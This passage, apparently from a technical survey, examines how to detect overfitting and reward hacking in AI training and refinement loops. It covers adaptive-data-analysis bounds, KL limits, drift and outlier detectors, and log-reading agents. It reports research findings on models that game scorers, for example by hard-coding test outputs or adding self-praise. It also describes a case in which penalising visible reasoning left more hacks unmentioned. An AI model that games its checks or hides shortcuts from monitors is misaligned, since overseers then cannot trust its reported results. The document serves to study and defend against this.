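The noise hides from the loop how individual hidden items affect the answers. With high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the visible score has been seriously wrong B times. For a fixed budget, the number of hidden items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. The proof assumes that the hidden items are independent draws from one distribution and that each item's score lies between 0 and 1.

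Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than most loops have. With 100 queries, a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, the theorem's constants require a hidden set of about 55 million items. The counting bound gives the same accuracy for 100 yes/no answers with about 14,600 items, and Thresholdout needs fewer items than that bound only beyond roughly 800,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants and note that tighter ones are possible. For a typical loop, Thresholdout is better understood as a sensible design than as a source of usable guarantees.

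A one-sided version of Thresholdout suits loops well because it uses its budget only when the visible score is higher than the hidden one. But the two sets must measure the same thing. On *SpecBench*, where the hidden tests were harder by design, Thresholdout would count the difference in scores as overfitting at every query and soon run out of budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards in machine learning contests, where competitors submit entries repeatedly and see their scores. It keeps one published number, the best error rate so far, and works with a fixed step size η:

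1. Measure the new entry's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Most entrants therefore learn only that their entry did not clearly improve on the best. The published best error rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so the contest's full history takes few bits to describe. The same counting argument shows that, with a suitable step size, the published best differs from the true one by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k entries. No method can do better than order √(log k/n).

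The Ladder's benefit appears in long runs. With 10,000 hidden items and 10,000 submissions, the bound for plain yes/no answers is 0.59, which is too loose to be useful. The Ladder with a step of 0.06 gives a bound of about 0.17. But the operator gets an accurate score only for the best entry and may miss an improvement smaller than the step.

Choosing the step in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. Under this version, which they describe as a heuristic, a new entry must beat the best one by more than one standard error of the difference between them, measured item by item. In simulations with 4,000 labels, the majority-vote attack quickly inflated ordinary leaderboard scores but had little effect on the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle, and the Ladder produced nearly the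 same ranking as the original leaderboard. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary leaderboard, but the evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulations, because little overfitting had occurred in the Kaggle contest.

The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several loops that share a hidden test and exchange results are in the same position as one contestant with several accounts, so the operator should count their queries together.

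Even a perfectly protected hidden test can differ from real use. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) makes a separate allowance for this difference when deciding whether a new version of an agent is really better. The hidden scores alone can't justify this allowance, so it needs separate support.

### How much real research agents overfit

Agents that build machine learning models are a good test of these worst-case bounds because they may check the same validation data hundreds of times. Earlier work on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle contests, found that choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would raise the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Performance also peaked and then declined in long runs, which researchers attributed to overfitting.

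*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traces most of that decline to inconsistent scoring. The researchers first let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as in the earlier work. The agents' average percentile rank against human contestants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The researchers then fixed the data split, hid the labels and scored every program outside the agent's control. Under this setup, the average rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72. An operator who took the earlier flat curve as a sign of overfitting would have stopped a search that could still improve with better scoring.

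To check for adaptation to the search data, Hambardzumyan and colleagues picked the final program in two ways, once using the data that had guided the search and once using data the search had never touched. The results were almost the same, and test performance kept improving either way. They conclude that noise, rather than memorization of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Fixed scoring reduces the role of luck, while external scoring also stops agents from gaming their own reports and keeps bugs in the agents' evaluation code from inflating the results.

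Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured adaptation more directly, using Claude Opus agents on eight machine learning tasks. In one experiment, agents that received only one bit of feedback per model, whether it beat the best so far, did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, with at most 50 queries and seven improvements, validation and test accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The simple yes/no bound would have allowed a gap of 2 to 6 points, depending on the size of the validation set.

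Their explanation is that successful methods can usually be described briefly. A few standard choices, such as the type of network and the training schedule, contain little information about individual validation items. To test this, they had a model summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. That agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

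They then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. At all 38, and at 6 of the other 64, new agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result. An operator can therefore check for overfitting without fresh test data by having a second agent rebuild the model from a short summary. However, a sound method that needs a long description would cause a false alarm.

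These agents had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation items, far more than most coding loops have. With the 93 hidden tests of an average *SpecBench* task, even ten yes/no answers give a bound of 24 points on the gap, so the small gaps on machine learning tasks are weak evidence about a loop with a short test suite. Rebuilding from a summary also can't detect an exploit that is easy to describe. For example, a new agent told to schedule only one transaction per workload would reproduce AdaEvolve's record score.

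## Measuring how far the outputs have drifted

Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, and held-out judges cost money at every check, so an operator may also want signals that need no second grader. The simplest of these track how much the outputs have changed since the loop began, which software can measure without grading anything. A policy that has found an exploit usually writes differently from the model it started as, but so does one that has learned something useful.

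### KL divergence as a budget

The standard measure is KL divergence. For a current policy π and a starting model π₀, it is

KL = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)] over answers y sampled from π.

To estimate the KL divergence of the current policy from the starting model, the operator samples answers from the current policy, computes each answer's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small per-token differences add up. If the tokens of a 300-token answer average −0.50 under the current policy and −0.52 under the starting model, the difference for that answer is 300 × 0.02, or 6 nats.

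Estimates from single answers are noisy and sometimes negative, although the true KL is never negative. A common remedy is to replace each token's difference with r − 1 − log r, where r is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current policy. This quantity is never negative, and its average is the same because r averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy.

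In training, KL usually appears as a penalty, and the algorithm maximizes the average proxy score minus β × KL. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(proxy score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the idealized optimizer described earlier, with λ = 1/β. As λ rises, the policy moves along a single path and its KL keeps growing. A fixed KL budget therefore picks a point on the path, as stopping early does, without changing the path. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that in practice a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did.

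A budget works only if the operator knows roughly where quality peaks. In Wang's experiment on school math, one judge had begun to fail after 5 to 7 nats and another after 13 to 16. A limit of 10 nats would have been too high for the first judge and lower than necessary for the second.

### What a KL limit misses

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that KL adds up changes in probability regardless of what they mean. Suppose the starting model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts and training raises this to 100%. On those prompts, the KL must be at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. Now suppose the judge overrates answers that open by praising the question, and half of the starting model's answers already do. If training makes every answer open that way, the KL can be as low as log 2, or 0.7 nats. A limit of 2 nats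 would block the real improvement and allow the exploit.

Experiments show a similar imbalance. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on coding tasks with visible unit tests. GPT-4 classified about 4% of the starting models' programs as gaming the tests, for example by hard-coding outputs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55–61%, and a KL penalty lowered it only to 42–48%. The penalty removed about a quarter of the added gaming, but also about 40% of the real improvement, measured by the share of programs that passed held-out tests.

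### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

For some kinds of scoring error, even a very strict KL limit isn't enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the scoring error. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. A normal distribution doesn't meet this condition, so it counts as light-tailed.

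Their proof constructs a policy that exploits the error. It takes a very large error t and raises the probability of errors above t to c/t, for some constant c, leaving the other outputs in their original proportions. The average error then rises by at least about c. The KL is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)],

which shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t³, and take c = 100 and t = 1,000,000. One output in 10,000 now has an error above 1,000,000. The average score rises by about 150, but the KL is only 0.003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average error could rise by no more than 0.08 at the same KL.

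True quality hardly changes, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are the same kind as before, so the score gain is almost entirely metric exploitation. A monitor that sampled 100 outputs would have about a 1% chance of including an exploit, and without one its KL estimate would be practically zero.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a real training run may not find one. Kwa and colleagues argue from a toy model that training under a KL cap would tend toward them. In this model, to raise the score without using more KL, the policy makes its exploits more severe and compensates by either making them rarer or letting the quality of its answers fall. Once the average score is high, letting quality fall is much more effective than making the exploits rarer.

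Another of their theorems applies to loops that select programs without changing any weights. If quality V and error X are independent, and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs as the score needed for selection rises. Selecting only extremely high scores would pick outputs with large errors that are no better than average.

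Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe either. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a scorer that rates very good and very bad answers exactly but ordinary answers with a lot of noise. The scorer has no bias at any level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary answers whose scores were raised by noise.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for sequences with extreme scores found one at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.019. These reward models therefore look light-tailed, although the search covered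 a tiny share of the possible sequences.

A score with fixed limits, such as a mark from 1 to 10 or a share of tests passed, can't have a heavy tail. The risk is greater with open-ended measures such as speed or profit. An operator can cap those scores, but a cap may create a new flaw. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a very large loss.

### Loops without log-probabilities

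Many loops use a commercial model that does not provide log-probabilities, or they revise a single essay or program. The operator can still count words, headings, bullet points and repeated phrases. The operator can also use an embedding model to convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measure how far the average embedding has moved since round 0. The average distance between the embeddings of several outputs for the same prompt measures diversity, which shrinks when a loop settles on one template.

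These measures have no natural threshold, because two batches from the same version also differ a little. The operator can compare many such pairs and set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of them exceed. Even then, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent checks is about 40%.

Simple counts would have revealed several of the failures described earlier. In the SimpleQA case, the answers gained headings and bullet points. When the lookup table replaced the real C compiler, the program shrank from 7,900 lines to 2,900, which is a reason to watch for drops as well as increases.

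Healthy runs trigger the same alarms. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science runs, answers grew to 4.1 and 2.4 times their original length when the model was trained against the weak judge, and to 2.8 and 1.6 times when it was trained against the strong judge. An alarm set at double the original length would have fired in three of the four runs, including the medical run whose HealthBench score held up to the end.

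*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) measures drift in an agent's actions. The method records how often each action follows the two before it in normal behavior, then calculates how surprising a new sequence is. It flags an episode whose surprise is more than two standard deviations above the normal mean. If surprise were normally distributed, this would flag about 2.3% of ordinary episodes. It would also flag an agent that had found a new and better strategy.

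### Outliers inside a reward model

A general embedding records a lot of information unrelated to quality. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. Its training objective favors information that predicts people's preferences and penalizes everything else. In this compressed space, overoptimized answers tended to appear as outliers, and the Cluster Separation Index tracked how far they had moved.

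Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this into a statistical test. They take the compressed answers of the starting model and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the answers vary in each direction. For a new answer s, they then calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

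This distance measures a shift in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A shift of 5 is half a standard deviation on the first axis and five standard deviations on the second, although the Euclidean distance is the same.

If the starting answers are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each new answer a p-value. An answer counts as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01. The alarm signal is the share of outliers among the current answers.

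About 1% of the starting model's own answers should be outliers by this rule. That is 10 in 1,000 answers, give or take 3, so 2% would be unusual. The true share may be higher because Miao and colleagues discard the more extreme starting answers to make the distribution closer to normal, so an operator should measure it on fresh answers from the starting model.

In tests with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as hacked answers appeared. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked by looking for known patterns, including excessive caution, off-topic replies and repetition. The tests show that the outliers match those patterns, but a new kind of exploit might not produce outliers. The evidence is mainly plots that show hacked and normal answers far apart, without rates of missed cases or false alarms.

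How well drift measurements detect hacking depends on the representation space and the distance used. On one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked answers, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not. In the representations of a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking, so drift measured with a general-purpose embedding may also be unreliable. The method that worked requires training a special reward model, so it can't be used in loops scored by a commercial judge.

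Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a training penalty. Runs with this penalty had few outliers, but that is weak evidence of better answers because the penalty acts directly on the distance that defines an outlier. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers are more independent evidence. With Llama2-7B, the model trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against the one trained without it and lost 16.3% on harmlessness prompts, and it won 28.2% and lost 24.2% on helpfulness prompts. An operator who adds such a penalty needs a different signal for the alarm.

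Energy loss in the policy's final layer takes less compute to measure. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) bases it on the total size of the layer's activations. Energy loss increased after training in every model and dataset tested, and an excessive increase often coincided with reward hacking. Since a rise alone can't serve as an alarm, someone has to decide for each model how much is excessive.

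Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from a reward model's internal activations. A second model, the Hacker, learned to get high scores while avoiding detection. Its outputs became examples of exploitation if they scored above the answer people preferred and the activations shifted in a direction unlike the usual one from a rejected answer to a preferred one.

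The Auditor outputs a probability A that an answer is genuine. In later training, the reward became R × A^γ, where R is the original score and γ sets the severity of the penalty. With γ = 1, an exploit scoring 8 with A = 0.1 earns 0.8, while a genuine answer scoring 6 with A = 0.9 earns 5.4. On the coding tasks, this reward reduced gaming to between 16% and 22%, and the programs passed slightly more held-out tests than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

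These results suggest that the Auditor separates many exploits from good work, because it kept real improvement that the KL penalty lost. They indirectly support using it as an alarm. To stop a run when the average A falls, an operator would need a threshold and a false-alarm rate measured on that loop.

### The self-internalization gap

All the measures of distance from the starting model share the same problem, which is that improvement also increases the distance. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measure how close the policy is to a version of itself that can see the grading criteria. They call the difference the self-internalization gap, and it works as follows:

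1. Put the rubric for each of 300 prompts into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per prompt.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric in view. Call it ℓ_cond.
3. Compute it again for the same answer and the same policy, but with only the prompt in view. Call it ℓ_prompt.
4. Average the differences over all 3,000 answers:

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond)

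Δ is at most zero, apart from sampling noise, and −Δ is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the same policy without it. Suppose the log-probabilities average −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, so Δ is −0.25. If they later average −0.55 and −0.65, Δ has risen to −0.10. When the policy isn't shown the rubric, it is now more likely to write the answers it would write with it. An operator stops when Δ peaks, so the method needs no fixed threshold.

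Within each of the four main runs, Δ tracked the score from the panel of three frontier judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak training judge, Δ peaked partway through and then leveled off or fell, but with the strong one it kept rising to the end. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, while the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

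The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise during training will correlate strongly. A straight line and a square-root curve, for example, have a correlation of 0.98. The two runs with the strong judge provide little evidence about the timing of a peak, because any measure that rose throughout would have peaked near the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies and the same weak judge. Δ and the panel's score both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion model. For the 32-billion model, Δ peaked at step 325, but the panel's score was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint, so stopping at the peak of Δ would have ended training slightly too early. The method has therefore correctly identified a mid-training peak in only three runs. All the policies came from the Qwen2.5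 family, and each setting had one run.

Across the three sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given up at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score. By this measure, the main benefit of stopping at the peak is less computing. If the operator of the 7-billion run had waited two more checkpoints to confirm the peak, training would have ended at step 300 instead of 475.

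In the weak-judge runs, the panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed high and stable, which makes it less likely that Δ rose because those answers were getting worse. Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because answers lengthened most in the weak-judge runs, where Δ stalled, and less in the strong-judge runs, where it kept rising.

The method needs a written rubric for every prompt and access to the policy's log-probabilities. It also inherits any flaw in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ was still rising at the end, although judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. A loop that revises only text doesn't change the model's weights, so Δ on a fixed set of prompts would stay the same.

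### Changing the form and keeping the content

Another approach is to test the loop's own judge directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a method for this from Shihab and colleagues, the evaluator stress test, which makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs. Some changes alter only the formatting, while others damage the content but keep the formatting. The test flags a checkpoint if its recent gains depend mostly on formatting.

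Suppose that at the start of a run, removing the headings and bold text lowers an answer's score by 0.3 points, while inserting factual errors lowers it by 2.0. Later, removing the formatting lowers the score by 1.5 points, and inserting errors lowers it by only 0.4. The score now depends mainly on presentation. A policy that had learned to be more accurate would not produce this pattern, so the test can distinguish one kind of exploitation from learning.

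The edits need checking, because a model asked to change only the formatting may also correct or damage the content, as GPT-4o may have done in Su's experiment. The test also detects only weaknesses related to the features someone thought to vary, so changing the layout could miss the persuasive wrong answers in Zhou's math experiment. The equivalent test for a program is to change its inputs in ways that should not affect the result, such as using new sizes for a graphics kernel.

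The published accuracy figures for the method are not good evidence for it. In 2025, Shihab and colleagues reported that their six detectors caught 81.7% of reward hacking episodes, and that 78.4% of the episodes flagged were reward hacking. They used 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, in settings such as Atari games and simulated robots. But none of the detectors changed any outputs, and two of them compared the proxy with the true objective, which most refinement loops cannot measure. A later version of the paper, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, attributes the same two figures to stress tests.

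The first figure also depends on how common hacking is. If hacking made up 20% of the labeled episodes, those results would imply a false-alarm rate of about 5.6% on normal episodes. In a loop where 2% of outputs were exploits, only 23% of the outputs the same detectors flagged would be exploits.

### Using drift to decide when to look

KL divergence, length, embedding distance, diversity and energy loss only show that something has changed. The self-internalization gap and stress tests can distinguish some exploitation from learning because they compare the outputs with a standard of quality. InfoRM's outliers and the Auditor can also do this when the exploits resemble those used to develop these methods.

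An operator can still use the less demanding signals to decide when to run a more demanding check. Suppose a run has 100 healthy checkpoints and a drift alarm fires on 5% of them. Calling the judge panel only after an alarm would cut panel checks from 100 to about five. Some exploits cause almost no drift, so the operator should also schedule a few panel checks at fixed intervals.

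## Reading the loop's own logs and reasoning

When a drift alarm fires, the operator can read the logs that most loops already save. These usually contain the prompts, outputs and scores, and may also contain the edits between versions and the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Reading them requires no gold labels or new outputs, but many exploits look harmless in a single entry. For example, a health answer that ends by inviting more questions looks merely polite, and the operator can only tell that nearly every answer now ends that way by comparing them with answers from earlier checkpoints.

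### A judge with a planted bias

To measure how well a log reader works, researchers need runs in which they know when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the training environment behind the planted-bias runs described earlier, to provide them. The policy's reward in CHERRL is

J_biased = J_clean + α × b

J_clean is an ordinary judge's score against the rubric. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words or phrases (such as "empower" or "feel free"), a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format such as three headed sections.

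The average gap between the two scores is therefore α times the share of answers with the feature. A gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20% of answers.

The onset rule described earlier used thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 for this gap and 15% to 30% for the shortcut's share of high-scoring answers. The rule doesn't test whether the clean score is still rising, so it marks the onset of the bias, which can come before true quality stops improving.

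Wang and colleagues tried each bias on both sets of training questions, for eight runs in total. Six of them led to exploitation.

| Run | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, closing remark | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
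| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A late onset did not mean less damage. Training with the clean judge alone raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the closing-remark bias, the score rose only to 43.2, and with the self-praise bias it fell to 36.1.

### Why some biases surface early

The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a successful answer has a given feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, calculated over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

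The idealized optimizer from earlier sections shows why this could happen. If p is the share of answers with the feature, then as the optimizer raises λ, the log-odds of p rise at the rate

α + (average clean score with the feature − average clean score without it).

Suppose the feature starts in 1% of answers and α is 0.5. For the feature to reach half of all answers, its log-odds must rise by log 99, or about 4.6. If answers with the feature score 0.1 higher on the clean judge, the rate is 0.6 and λ has to reach 7.7. If they score 0.1 lower, the rate is 0.4 and λ has to reach 11.5, about 50% higher. Ordinary training on good answers makes the first feature more common and the second less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring training pressures of this kind.

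The increase required also depends on how common the feature is at the start. If it begins in 0.1% of answers, its log-odds must rise by 6.9 for it to reach half of answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no exploitation because the feature was too rare at the start. In those runs, the policy would have had to add warm closings to instruction-following answers or a rigid format to health answers.

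The evidence for the odds ratio is weaker than it appears from the table. Across the six runs, its rank correlation with onset is −0.83, and a random ordering would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and computed the ratios over both the first 30 and the first 60 steps. In five of the six resulting comparisons, the word bias on health questions had a lower ratio than the format bias on instructions, yet the policy found the word bias far sooner. This may be partly because the format was harder to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%.

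Difficulty also affects how much time an operator has to catch a shortcut. In the main health run with the word bias, the shortcut went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. In the format run, it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. An operator who read the log every 50 steps could have missed the entire first rise but would have had two or three chances to catch the second.

### Eight detectors on six runs

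Wang and colleagues then tested detectors on the six runs with exploitation. Their own detector is a language-model agent that sees the prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. In its successful searches, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Read outputs from early, middle and late checkpoints and look for changes.
2. Propose a shortcut and count how often it appears at various checkpoints.
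3. Narrow the search to the steps where the count rises.
4. Read high-scoring outputs around those steps.
5. Report an onset with evidence.

The agent can also finish without an alert if no explanation holds up. For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same files to Claude Code with four different models and let it write its own analysis scripts. They also tried two simpler monitors that judged 16 evenly spaced steps, each in isolation, by reading the model's reasoning and answers on three examples per step. One of these monitors also received the proxy scores.

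| Detector | Total error (steps) | Largest error | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 82 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 84 | 0 | not reported |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 104 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 136 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 180 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 302 | 0 | $0.46 |
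| Step-by-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 146 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 188 | 3 | $0.003 |

Most of the best detector's error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late but within the range that the different thresholds produced. Its other five errors were between 4 and 16 steps.

The fairest test of the agent's procedure is a comparison with Claude Code running the same Qwen model. The agent's total error was 78 steps lower, but only because of one run, the word bias on instructions, where the agent was off by 16 steps and Claude Code by 104. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was slightly lower, 94 steps to the agent's 104. The procedure may prevent an occasional large error, but six runs are too few to show that it is generally more accurate.

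Both step-by-step monitors missed all three health runs. Sparse sampling can't fully explain this, because the monitors also read late checkpoints, where the shortcuts were common. A friendly closing or a sentence of self-praise looks normal in a health answer unless the reader knows that earlier answers lacked it. Even in the runs the monitors caught, results from repeated trials on the same log had a standard deviation of more than 100 steps, so the difference between their totals with and without the scores means little.

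The Claude Code detectors had a different problem. With Opus, the detector placed the format run's onset at step 121, which was 180 steps too early. Repeated trials with Opus had a standard deviation of only about 7 steps across four runs, including this one, so repeating the audit would probably have given the same wrong answer.

Some of these errors may be correct detections of a bias other than the planted one. Haiku placed the onset of the health self-praise run at step 158 instead of 460 and attributed it to growing answer length. The clean judge could also have a bias toward length, and the reference onset covers only the planted bias. In the same run, the 397B version of the detection agent came within one step of the onset but wrongly described the shortcut as a format template. An operator should read the evidence behind an alert before changing the judge to fix the reported bias.

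### No test on clean runs

Wang and colleagues plotted the scores from the two runs without exploitation but did not run any detector on them. The comparison therefore gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that raised an alert on every log would have scored no worse. Testing on both clean runs would not have been enough to establish a low rate, because two runs without an alert are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 clean runs without an alert. Even detecting every exploited run, as happened here, is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

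The detectors also ran after training had finished and had access to the whole log, so an error of 16 steps in locating the onset does not mean a live monitor would detect the exploit 16 steps late. At the true onset, a live monitor would have only early checkpoints and the first faint signs of the shortcut, without the obvious later examples that make it easy to recognize. Locating the onset also depends heavily on examining intermediate checkpoints. An exploratory version of the agent with an older Qwen model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the exploit but placed its onset at step 631, the end of the run, although the bias took hold at step 116.

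At present, the evidence supports using such an agent to choose a rollback point once other signals have shown that a run went wrong. Nobody has measured how often it would raise false alarms if used as a live alarm, and auditing every 10 steps of a 600-step run would create 60 chances for one. The 60 audits would be affordable, at a total of about $3 at the reported price.

### What evolutionary search changes

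The log of an evolutionary search records edits to programs, so a reader can check what kind of edit raised the score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs covered four search systems, five language models and 16 math and programming tasks, and each run lasted 100 iterations. A language model gave every edit one or more of nine labels, such as bug fix, architectural change (replacing a core part of the algorithm) or hyperparameter tuning (changing numbers such as a step size).

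Tuning was the most common label, but other kinds of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, 1.61 times for edits that made the code more efficient, and 3.58 times for edits that added or removed an outside library. The last figure is the least certain because it rests on 104 edits, and that was the only label on which the model and a human annotator did not agree well.

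None of the nine labels covers tricks aimed at the scorer, so an edit that exploited a loophole would appear in the data under an ordinary label. For instance, the lookup table that replaced a real C compiler would probably count as an architectural change. An operator can use the labels to see how a program changed, but not to determine whether the change exploited the scorer.

Pelleriti and colleagues found overfitting only when they rescored programs on private tests. In 30 pairings of a search system with a programming contest problem, the private result improved in nine, worsened in nine and stayed the same in twelve. Two of the nine declines were of three rating points or fewer, but others were very large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 points on the private tests even though its public score had risen, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 on the private tests.

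Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of a late gain comes from tuning alone. They took programs from the middle of runs, left their structure unchanged, and had an automatic optimizer try 24 settings of their numerical constants. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the full run's best score. On one geometry task, 100 iterations of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning a program from partway through the same run reached 0.886.

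Whether late tuning is exploitation depends on the score. If the score measures exactly what the user wants, as in a well-specified math problem, better constants are a real improvement, but if it comes from a few sample cases, the same edits can fit the constants to those cases. In either situation, if the log shows only tuning, the language model has probably stopped contributing new ideas, and a standard optimizer could probably finish the work with fewer calls.

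The logs also contain a lot of repetition. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. In one case, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and the search later restored the old line, deleted it and restored it again. The main text of the study describes these lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, they include lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower.

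Repetition is a poor sign of exploitation. It grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, including those whose private results improved, and it did not reliably rise or fall after a new best score. Other edit statistics depend heavily on the setup. On one task, the share of changed lines that only altered numbers was 20% when a model submitted edits and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. An operator therefore needs to set any threshold for such a measure separately for each loop.

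The sequence of edits that led to the winning program is more useful. Its median length was six edits on the math tasks and four on the programming tasks, since most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were dead ends. These few edits are quick to read, and a separate model can help, as GPT-5 did with finished programs in EvilGenie. Agents that reviewed their own search after a score jump gave mixed results.

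### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes state that they intend to take a shortcut. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that reading this reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking in coding tasks than reading actions and outputs alone. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it watched, as when GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini.

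This method fails when the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it. A training run at Google shows how the reward can make that more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results.

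Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the frequency of those terms stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

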